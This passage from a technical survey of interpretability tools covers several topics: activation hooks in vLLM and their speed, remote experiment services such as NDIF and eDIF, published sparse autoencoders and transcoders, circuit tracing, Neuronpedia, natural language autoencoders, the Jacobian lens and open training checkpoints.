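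Version 1, dated 4 November 2026, includes workers for recording hidden states, recording queries and keys, and steering. All three now run inside CUDA graphs by default. Developers can write new workers with ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these workers run only with CUDA graphs turned off.

IBM's publicity makes vLLM-Hook look more capable than it is. *A new way of debugging open-weight models*, from IBM, suggests that a company could upload examples of a model's mistakes and have the tool find the connections responsible. But Ko and colleagues write that users have to identify the important components beforehand, outside vLLM, and that this step is beyond the project's scope. Ko and Chen's conference slides, *vLLM.hook* (2026), report a survey of more than 600 papers and put the tool's "programmability" at 100 per cent, against 12 per cent for vLLM's built-in extraction of hidden states. The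 tool comes with only three workers, so the 100 per cent can at most mean that someone could write a worker for each method.

According to the README for IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the built-in extraction requires a second, smaller model of the kind engines use to guess upcoming tokens, which leaves less memory for the KV cache.

nnsight's vLLM backend suits experiments that don't fit a fixed list of options. Researchers write their own operations between the model's steps, much as they would in nnsight's standard version or on its shared remote service. vLLM-Lens's developers found this approach hard to debug. In April 2026 they also reported that the backend worked with only one release of vLLM and lacked pipeline parallelism, though nnsight's team had recently added tensor parallelism.

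| Tool | Access points | Parallelism | Models | How to add something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Tensor, pipeline, expert and data, across machines | Tested up to Kimi-K2.5 | Edit the plugin's source |
| interp-engine | 34 named points | Not stated in the announcement | More than 50 validated | Combine existing points |
| vLLM-Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries and keys; steering | Tensor | One configuration file per model and task | Write a worker or an analyzer |
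| nnsight on vLLM (April 2026) | Chosen in the user's code | Tensor | Those in the one vLLM release it supported | Write it in the experiment |

None of these tools provides gradients through vLLM, because the engine doesn't keep the intermediate values that gradients require. Training a steering vector by gradient descent, or estimating the effects of many patches from gradients, still requires Hugging Face's code. Researchers can do the gradient work there on a few texts, then apply the result to thousands of texts in vLLM.

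All of these tools must also keep up with vLLM. According to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), the project merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, and supports more than 1,000 model architectures. A plugin that relies on vLLM's internal records can break when those records change, so an instrumentation recipe should state the versions of both vLLM and the plugin.

### How much faster the tools are

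vLLM-Lens's developers compared it with other software on a single GPU. They used OPT-30B to complete 1,000 prompts and recorded every token's activation at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as version 0.6.3 of nnsight's vLLM backend and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM without any recording.

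By these figures, nnsight on a fast engine was slower than plain Hugging Face code. The developers think this was mostly due to problems that nnsight's team was already fixing. In a provisional test, a revised version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The 10.6 figure therefore applies to only one release and isn't a good basis for choosing a tool now.

The developers also warn that the comparison may favour vLLM-Lens because they tuned it on the same computer cluster they used for the test. But they expect a larger advantage in real audits, where one batch can mix steered requests, probes and ordinary questions.

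Blum and colleagues measured a much smaller gap when they steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The time between tokens was 2.5 times as long with nnsight as with plain vLLM, and 5.4 times as long with TransformerLens. By the vLLM-Lens figures, TransformerLens would be more than 50 times slower than plain vLLM. Blum and colleagues timed the wait for each token, whereas the Institute's developers timed a whole dataset, which also depends on how many texts fit into a batch. OPT-30B's weights take up 60 GB, which leaves little room for large batches. Someone who tries prompts one at a time should therefore expect a smaller gain than someone who processes a large dataset.

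Blum and colleagues also claim overheads "up to two orders of magnitude lower" than those of existing tools. Steering one layer slowed generation by 1.2 per cent in OrigaMI and by 154 per cent in nnsight, so the overhead was over 100 times smaller. Generation with steering was 2.5 times as fast in OrigaMI as in nnsight.

Version 0 of vLLM-Hook added little delay in IBM's own test but much more in an outside one. In IBM's test, Ko and Chen used the small model Phi-3-mini. Generation took 2.67 seconds in plain vLLM, 2.71 seconds with steering in vLLM-Hook and 25.1 seconds with steering in Hugging Face's code. In the outside test, reported in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states at every layer with one request arriving per second. The median wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds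 to 152–252 milliseconds, and each later token took five to eight times as long.

Both results can be correct. Steering adds a vector that is already on the GPU, but version 0's recording made the model wait while each layer's activations moved to CPU memory, and also prevented CUDA graph replay. Version 1 was designed to fix the graph replay problem. Ko and colleagues describe its overhead as small but give no figure.

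The connection between GPU and CPU limits how fast any tool can save activations. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, which copies activations in the background and slowed offline generation by at most 7 per cent. Processing prompts produces activations much faster than generating text, and in tests that only processed prompts, a small set of hooks added 13 to 32 per cent to the running time. All 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, added 575 to 726 per cent. Choosing a few layers in advance can therefore save more time than switching tools.

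Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add further overhead because they have large matrices of their own. In Blum and colleagues' tests, one SAE increased the time per token by 3 to 9 per cent, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 14 to 43 per cent. On a 70-billion-parameter model, five SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, which reduced the number of requests the engine could process at once from about 50 to 35.

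Lin reports that interp-engine ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 7 times faster than Hugging Face in a demonstration of one analysis method, and with over 40 times the throughput (the total amount of text processed per second). As with vLLM-Lens, the speed-up probably depends on how many texts run together. No outside group seems to have tested either tool's speed. Yu and colleagues and Blum and colleagues did not develop the older tools, but each group compares them with a product of its own.

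### Whether the fast tools give the right activations

A fast engine is no use if its hooks read the wrong tensors. Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and Hugging Face Transformers. They found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped correct them. The announcement doesn't identify the engines or the errors, so readers can't tell from it whether any published result is affected. The repository includes the comparison scripts, so others can repeat the checks on the versions they use.

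Agreement between engines is good evidence that a hook is in the right place, especially when different people wrote the code. The evidence is weaker when one tool's developers used another's output as their reference, because they can reproduce its errors.

A hook that only reads values can also change the model's output. Fused kernels can keep intermediate values at higher precision, and a hook placed between their steps forces the engine to round those values and write them to memory. Yu and colleagues tested their own hooks for this effect in a small Qwen3 model on vLLM. Most hooks left the output bit-for-bit identical. Recording queries and keys at 16-bit precision changed it slightly, but recording them at 32-bit precision did not.

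Researchers can check whether the hooks change the model's output by running the same prompts in the same batch with the hooks on and off, always choosing the most probable token, and comparing the texts. Identical texts don't prove that the logits are identical, so a study that depends on small differences in probability should compare the logits too.

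## Running experiments on shared remote models

Even with a fast engine, researchers still need GPUs, and the Kimi-K2.5 probe run needed 16 of them. With a shared service, one institution keeps a large model loaded, and researchers elsewhere send it their experiments. The model may take up hundreds of gigabytes, while an experiment is often a few lines of code, so sending the experiment is much easier than moving the model.

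Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built such a system. Researchers write experiments with nnsight, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University, runs them.

### From Python code to an intervention graph

Here is the three-neuron experiment in nnsight, as the paper presents it apart from small changes in naming:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

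lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
w_out = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    w_out.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()

print(lm.tokenizer.decode(out["logits"][:, -1].argmax()))   # " lie"
```

In the design the paper describes, nnsight records the operations while Python works through the indented block, without running the model. It can also check the operations' shapes and number types. At the end of the block it has an intervention graph, a description of the experiment that researchers can store, put under version control or send to another machine.

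The model's computation graph has two kinds of node. Apply nodes are operations, here PyTorch modules such as `down_proj`, and variable nodes are the values that pass between them. The experiment is defined as a second graph of the same kind. Edges called getters carry values from the model into the experiment, and edges called setters carry values back.

| Operation in the experiment | Link to the model | Effect during the run |
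|---|---|---|
| Get the input of `down_proj` | Getter | The neuron activations enter the experiment |
| Select three neurons at the last token | None | The experiment narrows the change to three numbers |
| Set them to 10 | Setter | The changed activations go into `down_proj` |
| Get the model's output | Getter | The logits enter the experiment |
| Save | None | The server includes the logits in its reply |

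With `remote=True`, nnsight sends this graph and the prompt to NDIF. The server runs the model with the change applied and returns the saved output. The last line of the script picks the top token on the researcher's own computer.

That last step is wasteful because the reply contains a logit for every vocabulary entry at all five token positions, about 1.3 MB at 16 bits. If the researcher moved `argmax` inside the block, the server would return a single number. The difference is trivial here but grows quickly with longer texts and more layers.

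An intervention graph also can't contain cycles, because no value can depend on itself. For example, a researcher can't read layer 20's output and write the result into layer 5 of the same run, since layer 20's output already depends on layer 5. Formally, for a getter from model value v to experiment operation a′ and a setter from experiment value v′ to model operation a, the paper rules out any path from a to v or from v′ to a′.

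This rule would be too strict if it applied to the experiment as a whole. The three-neuron example writes at layer 16 and then reads the logits, which depend on layer 16. The example is valid only if the rule applies separately to each connected piece of the experiment. The edit and the reading of the logits share no nodes, so they count as two pieces.

Current versions of nnsight seem to work differently. PyPI's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4 (November 2026) doesn't mention intervention graphs. According to the page, researchers write ordinary Python in the order the steps happen, and nnsight runs that code interleaved with the model's forward pass. The code receives the real tensor once the model reaches the relevant module. Users will notice little difference because `trace`, `.save()` and `remote=True` remain, although the examples now load a class called `TransformersModel`. The change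 could matter more on the server, because the paper's case for safe sharing depends on a graph of known operations, and arbitrary Python is much harder to check.

### Many users, one copy of the model

NDIF keeps one copy of each hosted model in GPU memory, and all users' experiments run on that copy. In the published design, the server accepts only operations on a fixed list and does not give experiments direct access to the parameters. Otherwise, one user could change a weight and silently corrupt the next user's results.

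Users can still imitate a change to the weights. Suppose a module computes y = Wx and a researcher wants to know what the model would do with W + ΔW. The experiment's code reads x, computes ΔW · x and adds it to y. The rest of the model then runs exactly as if the weights had changed, while W stays the same for everyone else.

NDIF uses tensor parallelism for Llama-3.1-405B. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the server runs an intervention on all of the model's shards and gathers the results, so researchers don't have to write that code.

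Garcon, the internal Anthropic tool that TransformerLens's core features are based on, also gives researchers remote access to large models. But its users can run arbitrary code on the server, so they can't safely share a model, and each needs a separate copy. If ten people studied a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B this way, they would need 160 GPUs with 80 GB each, instead of the 16 needed for one shared copy.

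Petals avoids the safety problem by keeping researchers' code off the server. It is a peer-to-peer network in which participants contribute GPUs and each machine hosts some of a model's layers. To patch an activation, a researcher's computer downloads the hidden states at that layer, changes them and sends them back. The researcher can use any code, but every intervention requires two transfers.

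### What the speed tests measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a computing cluster on which they had to load the model first. They patched activations in a batch of 32 prompts, using OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. On NDIF, it was negligible because the models were already loaded. Communication with the NDIF server added a roughly constant delay for all model sizes. NDIF was faster overall for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

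Since the gain comes from skipping the loading step, it shrinks over a long session. If loading takes L seconds and each remote request adds c seconds, then n requests finish sooner on NDIF only while

n · c < L

If loading the model on the cluster takes, say, 20 seconds and NDIF adds a 1-second delay to each request, the total times are equal after 20 requests. The comparison also leaves out the time spent waiting for a slot on the cluster or behind other people's requests on NDIF. I don't think it matters much for choosing between the two, because most people who need NDIF don't have a suitable cluster.

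The comparison with Petals used private copies of both systems on a server with one A6000 card and a network connection of about 60 MB per second. Plain inference took about the same time on both. Activation patching was much faster on NDIF because it computed the result on the server and returned only that. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, the residual stream at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B takes up 10.5 MB, so patching each of the 80 layers in turn would mean 28 seconds of transfers at 60 MB per second. Because the private copy of Petals ran on one server, the test doesn't include the delays between participants' machines in a real peer-to-peer network.

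### A European pilot

In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested whether another institution could run the same kind of service. They installed NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, on a server with eight 48 GB A6000 cards. They gave 16 researchers in seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants, free access from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The server handled requests in order of arrival.

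GPT-2 small occupied one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model used two GPUs, and a 70-billion-parameter model used five. Different models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2's half a gigabyte of weights tied up 48 GB. At 16 bits per weight for the two larger models, the weights of all three total about 158 GB, or 41 per cent of the server's GPU memory. Experiments need some of the remaining memory as working space, but those on GPT-2 need very little. The team also had to find the right number of GPUs for each model by trial and error.

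Daily requests rose to a peak of more than 700 in the final week. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, which both fit on a consumer GPU, and only occasionally used the 70-billion-parameter model. Some asked for larger models, and others for compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that a shared service will lead researchers to use larger models, though six weeks may have been too short for them to scale up.

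Models sometimes froze, and those spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. Saving the residual stream at every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produces 1.3 MB per token, or 131 GB for 100,000 tokens. Downloading that much data at 60 MB per second would take 36 minutes. A steering vector averaged on the server would be only 16 KB. Researchers can avoid many long downloads by doing more of the analysis remotely, and participants asked for built-in functions to make this easier.

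About half of survey respondents estimated that eDIF saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time. A third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more. These shares would be consistent with only six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback.

They also tried the software on a university supercomputer with AMD GPUs. The model code needed only minor changes, but the supercomputer's rules were a bigger obstacle. The machine didn't support the container software that NDIF relies on, and it ends jobs after a fixed time, whereas a shared model has to stay loaded. Universities that already own a supercomputer may therefore still need separate machines for a service like this.

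### What NDIF offers now

NDIF runs on machines at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. A June 2026 copy of NDIF's homepage lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. The H200 machine has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, so Llama-3.1-405B at 16 bits would fill 72 per cent of it. Each A40 machine has 192 GB, enough for one 70-billion-parameter model. NDIF therefore can't keep many large models loaded at once.

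NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models, and refers users to a status page for the full selection. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and an image generator, and offers to load other models on demand, including checkpoints saved during training, which could help researchers study how a mechanism develops. None of the models named on these pages is as recent or as large as Kimi-K2.5.

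Access is free but restricted. *Get Started* describes the models as open for public use, while NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded hardware to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for the probe-training library lmprobe, says that NDIF admits only US-based users and that the library's remote functions haven't been fully tested. NDIF also has a web application, Workbench, for people who don't want to write code.

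The money comes mainly from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern. NSF had committed $6.2 million of this by August 2025, and the award ends on 30 April 2028, according to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal awards.

It is harder to tell how much research depends on the service. NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. But a paper can cite nnsight after using it only on a local GPU, so citations don't measure how many experiments ran on NDIF. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 progress report on a national programme that gives researchers computing resources, still describes what NDIF "will provide", although the service is already open.

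### Outages, withdrawn models and privacy

Researchers who rely on one operator cannot run their experiments when its service is unavailable. NDIF's grant has an end date, and even a well-supported service can be down for days. For example, NHR@FAU, a German university computing centre, offers ordinary access to language models. Its *Request LLM API key & documentation* records that the service went down for planned maintenance on 31 August 2026 and that most models were not back until 8 September.

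Operators also replace models. Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview* logs such changes on a US research cloud that also offers ordinary access. Jetstream added Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in December 2024 and removed it less than six months later. It kept DeepSeek R1 for 15 months. Peer review can easily take longer than six months, so the model may be gone by the time a reviewer asks for another experiment. If the weights are open, researchers can load the same model elsewhere if they can find the GPUs. An operator can also change the weights' revision, the numerical precision or the nnsight version without changing the model's name.

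Using a shared server also reduces privacy. The server needs access to the prompt and the experiment to run them, so its operator can read both. That may rule out a shared service for medical records or unpublished attacks on a model. Heithoff and colleagues list access controls and compliance with European data protection law among their plans for eDIF. NDIF's server code is public, so a laboratory can run a private copy, but then it has to pay for its own hardware.

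### Could companies offer the same access?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues want companies to offer this kind of access to closed models by running the same software on their own servers. In a 2024 memo, *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, project leader David Bau also distinguishes probing a model from taking custody of its weights. Companies don't appear to have adopted the idea in their public products. *The Fabric* still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that let users see only inputs and outputs.

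Companies have a technical reason to be cautious, because anyone who can both write a matrix's input and read its output can copy the matrix. If y = Wx, setting one entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0 makes y equal to one column of W. In the two-GPU example above, setting the neurons to (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the output (1, 0), the first column of W_out. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 14,336 such readings, one per neuron, would reveal all of W_out. NDIF's ban on direct access to parameters protects users from each other but doesn't keep the weights secret, which is not a problem for models whose weights are already public.

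A company would therefore have to restrict the interface further, for example by limiting how much data each user receives. At 60 MB per second, someone could copy a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B (810 GB) in under four hours, but with a limit of 1 GB a day it would take more than two years. Such a limit would still allow most patching experiments, which return only a few numbers. It wouldn't protect single matrices, since W_out for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B is only 117 MB. To protect those, the company would also have to restrict which activations users can read and write, which would make some experiments impossible.

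## Released dictionaries, circuit graphs and fully open models

Researchers can use a shared server instead of loading a large model themselves, and published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of training their own. Training an SAE can take far more compute than using a trained one, which needs only two matrix multiplications per activation. Goodfire estimates that training a useful SAE takes tens of millions of tokens for a small model and billions for one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. The company used 476 GPU-hours just to record the activations of one layer of Kimi.

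A few companies and research groups therefore train SAEs and publish the weights. Researchers often call a trained SAE a dictionary, because it writes each activation as a sum of directions from a fixed list. A full set of dictionaries can be larger than the model. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes an SAE for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. Each has 81,920 features, and every feature has one vector of 5,120 numbers for reading and another for writing:

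2 × 81,920 × 5,120 × 64 = 53.7 billion parameters

That is about twice as many as the model has. Someone studying a single layer needs only one of these SAEs, which takes up 1.7 GB at 16-bit precision.

### What other researchers need to know about an SAE

The SAE objective given earlier penalises the sum of the feature values, which also makes useful features weaker than they should be. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalise the number of active features instead:

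L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The reconstruction error is unchanged, and ‖f‖₀ counts the nonzero features. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and sets values below it to zero. *Qwen-Scope* uses a top-k rule, which keeps only the 50 or 100 largest values per token. Suppose the encoder computes (0.3, 2.0, 0.9, 5.0) for four features. ReLU keeps all four, JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keeps the second and fourth, and top-k with k = 3 drops only the first. Loading an SAE with the wrong rule therefore produces different features from the same weights.

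The formula can also differ in its constants. The version in the first section subtracts b_dec from the activation before encoding it. McDougall and colleagues train their SAEs this way but build the subtraction into b_enc before publishing, so a user who follows the earlier formula subtracts b_dec twice. They also rescale activations during training, then adjust the weights so that users can use raw activations. If a publisher skips that adjustment, users need the scale factor.

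Users also have to know exactly where the activations came from. McDougall and colleagues train SAEs at three places in each layer: the attention heads' outputs before the output matrix, the MLP's output after normalisation, and the residual stream after the MLP. They number layers from zero, whereas *Qwen-Scope* lists them from one. The model card *olmo 3 7b think saes* states that its layer L means `hidden_states[L + 1]` in Hugging Face's code.

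The model version matters because chat training changes activations. All but one of the models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have had no chat training. McDougall and colleagues also publish a chat-model version of every SAE, which they make by training the base-model SAE further on Gemma's own answers to users' prompts.

An SAE can learn features only for what appears in its training data. The Qwen team used in-house data, so outsiders can use its SAEs but can't retrain them. The file revision can also matter. Goodfire warns in *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* that it first uploaded an incorrect version of one SAE and replaced it with the right one on 17 April.

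SAELens, an open library for training and loading SAEs, stores the settings in a configuration file next to the weights and can download a published SAE with one command, given its release name and identifier. According to Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the identifier isn't always the name of a hook point, so users should take the hook from the configuration. To check that the SAE loaded correctly, they can run it on ordinary text and compare the number of active features with the published figure. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives an average of 121 for the 70B model, so a result of several thousand would point to a loading error.

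### The largest models with public dictionaries

| Collection | Largest model | Coverage of that model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 27B | Selected layers |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer and sublayer, with 32K or 128K features |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 27B | Three places in every layer, with 16K or 256K features, and up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Residual stream at all 40 layers, with 32K or 128K features |
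| Goodfire's Llama SAEs (2025) | Llama-3.3-70B | Layer 50 |
| Goodfire's R1 SAEs (2025) | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | Layer 37, with 28,672 features in the mathematics SAE |

DeepSeek-R1 seems to be the largest model with a public dictionary. Goodfire trained an SAE on the larger Kimi K2 Thinking, but a June 2026 copy of Goodfire's public model list doesn't include that SAE. For models above 35 billion parameters, the collections in the table cover only one layer per model, so researchers can't use them to trace a computation across layers.

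Goodfire's mathematics SAE for R1 has about 411 million parameters and fits on a laptop, but R1 itself needs 671 GB at 8 bits. Goodfire therefore also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Researchers without GPUs can use these to see what a feature responds to, though they can't try new texts or steer the model.

Steering R1 takes some knowledge of the model, even with enough GPUs. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering failed from the first token of R1's reasoning and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this phrase as part of the prompt, because more than 95 per cent of its English reasoning begins with "Okay,". With some features, very strong steering returned R1 to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent.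 Goodfire hadn't studied either effect systematically.

It is also unclear how good these dictionaries are. McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality, and list the features that SAEs miss as an open problem. Their team at Google DeepMind has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Looking for meaningful directions without training a dictionary takes less compute. *ICA Lens* does this with independent component analysis, a statistical method that finds directions along which most words score near zero and a few score very high.

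### How a circuit graph is built

An SAE shows which features are active but not how one feature leads to another. Transcoders help trace these links. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input x and learns to produce a prediction ŷ of the MLP's output. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and examine the transcoder's features instead of neurons.

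In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library, circuit-tracer, that links these features into graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface. The first Gemma graphs used transcoders from the original Gemma Scope, so the project didn't have to train its own. The method has four steps:

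1. The library builds a replacement model by swapping every MLP for its transcoder. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original run and adds each transcoder's error back, so the output for this prompt stays the same.
2. It computes how much each feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. With attention and normalisation fixed, these direct effects are linear, so contributions simply add up. The result is an attribution graph.
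3. It prunes the graph, removing features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
4. The researcher changes a feature's value in the original model and checks whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose feature A has an activation of 4, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to feature T in a later layer, so A contributes 2.0. If feature B contributes 0.3 and the error terms 0.7, T receives 3.0 in total. Removing B leaves a simpler graph that accounts for 90 per cent of T's input, but this includes the 23 per cent that comes from the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

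### A graph for an acronym

McDougall and colleagues trace the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. The obvious continuation is "DA", and to produce it the model has to bring the initials of "Data" and "Authority" to the last position. Their circuit graph runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the next token.

They built this graph with several kinds of transcoder and counted how many features it took to reach a given share of the total influence. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than ordinary ones. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can do what would otherwise take similar features in several layers. But cross-layer transcoders are larger. For a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 3 1B, they have 351 combinations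 of reading and writing layers instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues published cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models.

Adding a skip connection also made the graphs smaller. This connection is a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to the predicted output, so the features can represent mainly what a linear map can't. But a graph with fewer features isn't necessarily a fuller explanation, because the skip matrix computes part of the MLP's output and has no labelled features.

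The most important step for this prompt may be the one where attention carries information from "Data" and "Authority" to the last position. The method treats the attention pattern as given, so the graph can show that a feature at "Data" raises the score of "DA", but not why the last position attended to "Data". In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a version of circuit tracing that also covers attention, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

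A researcher could test the graph by switching off the features at "Data" in the original model. If "DA" stayed just as likely, the graph would probably describe the replacement model rather than Gemma, though other components might have compensated. Even a successful test would provide evidence about only one acronym.

### Neuronpedia as a shared reference

Neuronpedia gives every feature in its collections a page with a permanent address. Visitors can see the texts that activate the feature, the tokens it makes more likely, and usually a short description written by a language model. They can also type in their own text, steer some models, or build and share circuit graphs without writing code. The site accepts SAEs from outside researchers and lets users download its data in bulk. Its code has been open source since March 2025.

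Neuronpedia's page for feature 25373 in layer 1 of the small model Pythia-70M shows why feature labels need checking. It labels the feature "references to seals and sealing processes in various contexts". GPT-4o-mini wrote the label, and nobody had scored it. The examples come from 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens in total, so a rare second meaning might not appear among them. The page also lists the hook name, layer, context size and number format, which other researchers need in order to check the label on new text.

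By November 2026, Neuronpedia covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models and had 1.3 million explanations from the community, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the explanations remain hypotheses until someone tests them.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders for open-weight models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor is trained to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so people don't have to label activations by hand.

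Anthropic published the training code and several trained pairs. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that Neuronpedia hosts the pairs for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. Describing every token of a 500-token answer takes 32 requests, so a user can describe fewer than four such answers an hour. Researchers running larger studies need a higher limit or their own GPUs.

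A description is easier to read than a list of features, but it can be wrong. Lin and Chanin warn that these models confabulate and ask researchers to develop tests that are hard to game. A description can contain false details and still give the reconstructor enough information to recover the vector, so good reconstruction doesn't rule out confabulation. Before relying on a description, researchers should check it by another method, such as changing the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

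Lin and Chanin also gave Gemma's verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation. The verbalizer sometimes produced a sensible label, similar to Neuronpedia's existing one. They don't know why this works and call the experiment unscientific, but it could be a way to draft labels for large dictionaries with little compute.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a vector in the middle of the model already has the form the output matrix expects. The Jacobian lens first estimates how later layers will transform the vector. *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, defines it as

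lens_ℓ(h) = unembed(J_ℓ · h), where J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

J_ℓ is a matrix that describes how small changes at layer ℓ affect the final residual stream, averaged over many texts and over the current and later tokens. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output matrix maps the first to "web" and the second to "spider". For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives "web". If a unit change in the first number changes the final vector by (0.2, 0.9) on average, the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

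Lin and Chanin (2026) give a similar example in *Welcome to the J-Space*. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens ranks "spiders" first. By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered the lens in its interface for 12 models and ready-made matrices for 36, the largest of which was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Computing these matrices requires gradients, but using one takes a single extra multiplication.

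The first outside tests gave mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the Jacobian lens paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the lens worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested. In early layers, its median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. Testing on the next token favours the logit lens, since the Jacobian lens also averages over effects on later tokens. GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the Qwen model. Even so, the result is a good reason not to simply replace the logit lens with the Jacobian lens.

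The published formula isn't enough to reproduce the lens matrices. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that the ready-made lenses measure effects on the next-to-last layer, not the last. Recording a layer's input instead of its output produced the neighbouring layer's matrix, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, so the difference could be mistaken for noise. With the right conventions, the similarity was 0.998.

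### What fully open models add

The Olmo lenses cover several stages of training, which is possible only because Olmo's developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes intermediate checkpoints. With only the final weights, researchers can find a feature or circuit but can't tell when it appeared or which texts the model had been trained on by then.

Pythia, released in 2023, offers checkpoints and training data. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appear after about 1,000 training steps. A researcher can use neighbouring checkpoints to narrow down the time and then examine the texts from that period. To test whether these texts caused the change, the researcher would have to resume training from an earlier checkpoint without them and see whether the heads still appear. This is affordable for a small model but not for one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

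On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended as a more modern counterpart to Pythia. All five share an architecture and a training recipe, so researchers can isolate the effect of size. The release includes checkpoints from throughout training, code, logs, evaluation results and shorter experiments with other architectures. Ai2 suggests branching from a checkpoint to test a different recipe. The announcement doesn't list the training data among the released items, so anyone planning to trace a behaviour to particular texts would first need to check whether the data is available.

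Ai2 says outsiders have used its open releases to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of some reasoning abilities and reuse of human-written text. The last two would have been hard to study with the model weights alone.

Olmicro's models are hybrids, which usually means that some layers use a more efficient mechanism in place of full attention. Interpretability tools may need changes to handle them. For example, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 have full attention only in every fourth layer, and Neuronpedia's attention-head viewer at first misnumbered their layers. Lin and Chanin reported the correction in July 2026.

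## Benchmarks that compare interpretability methods

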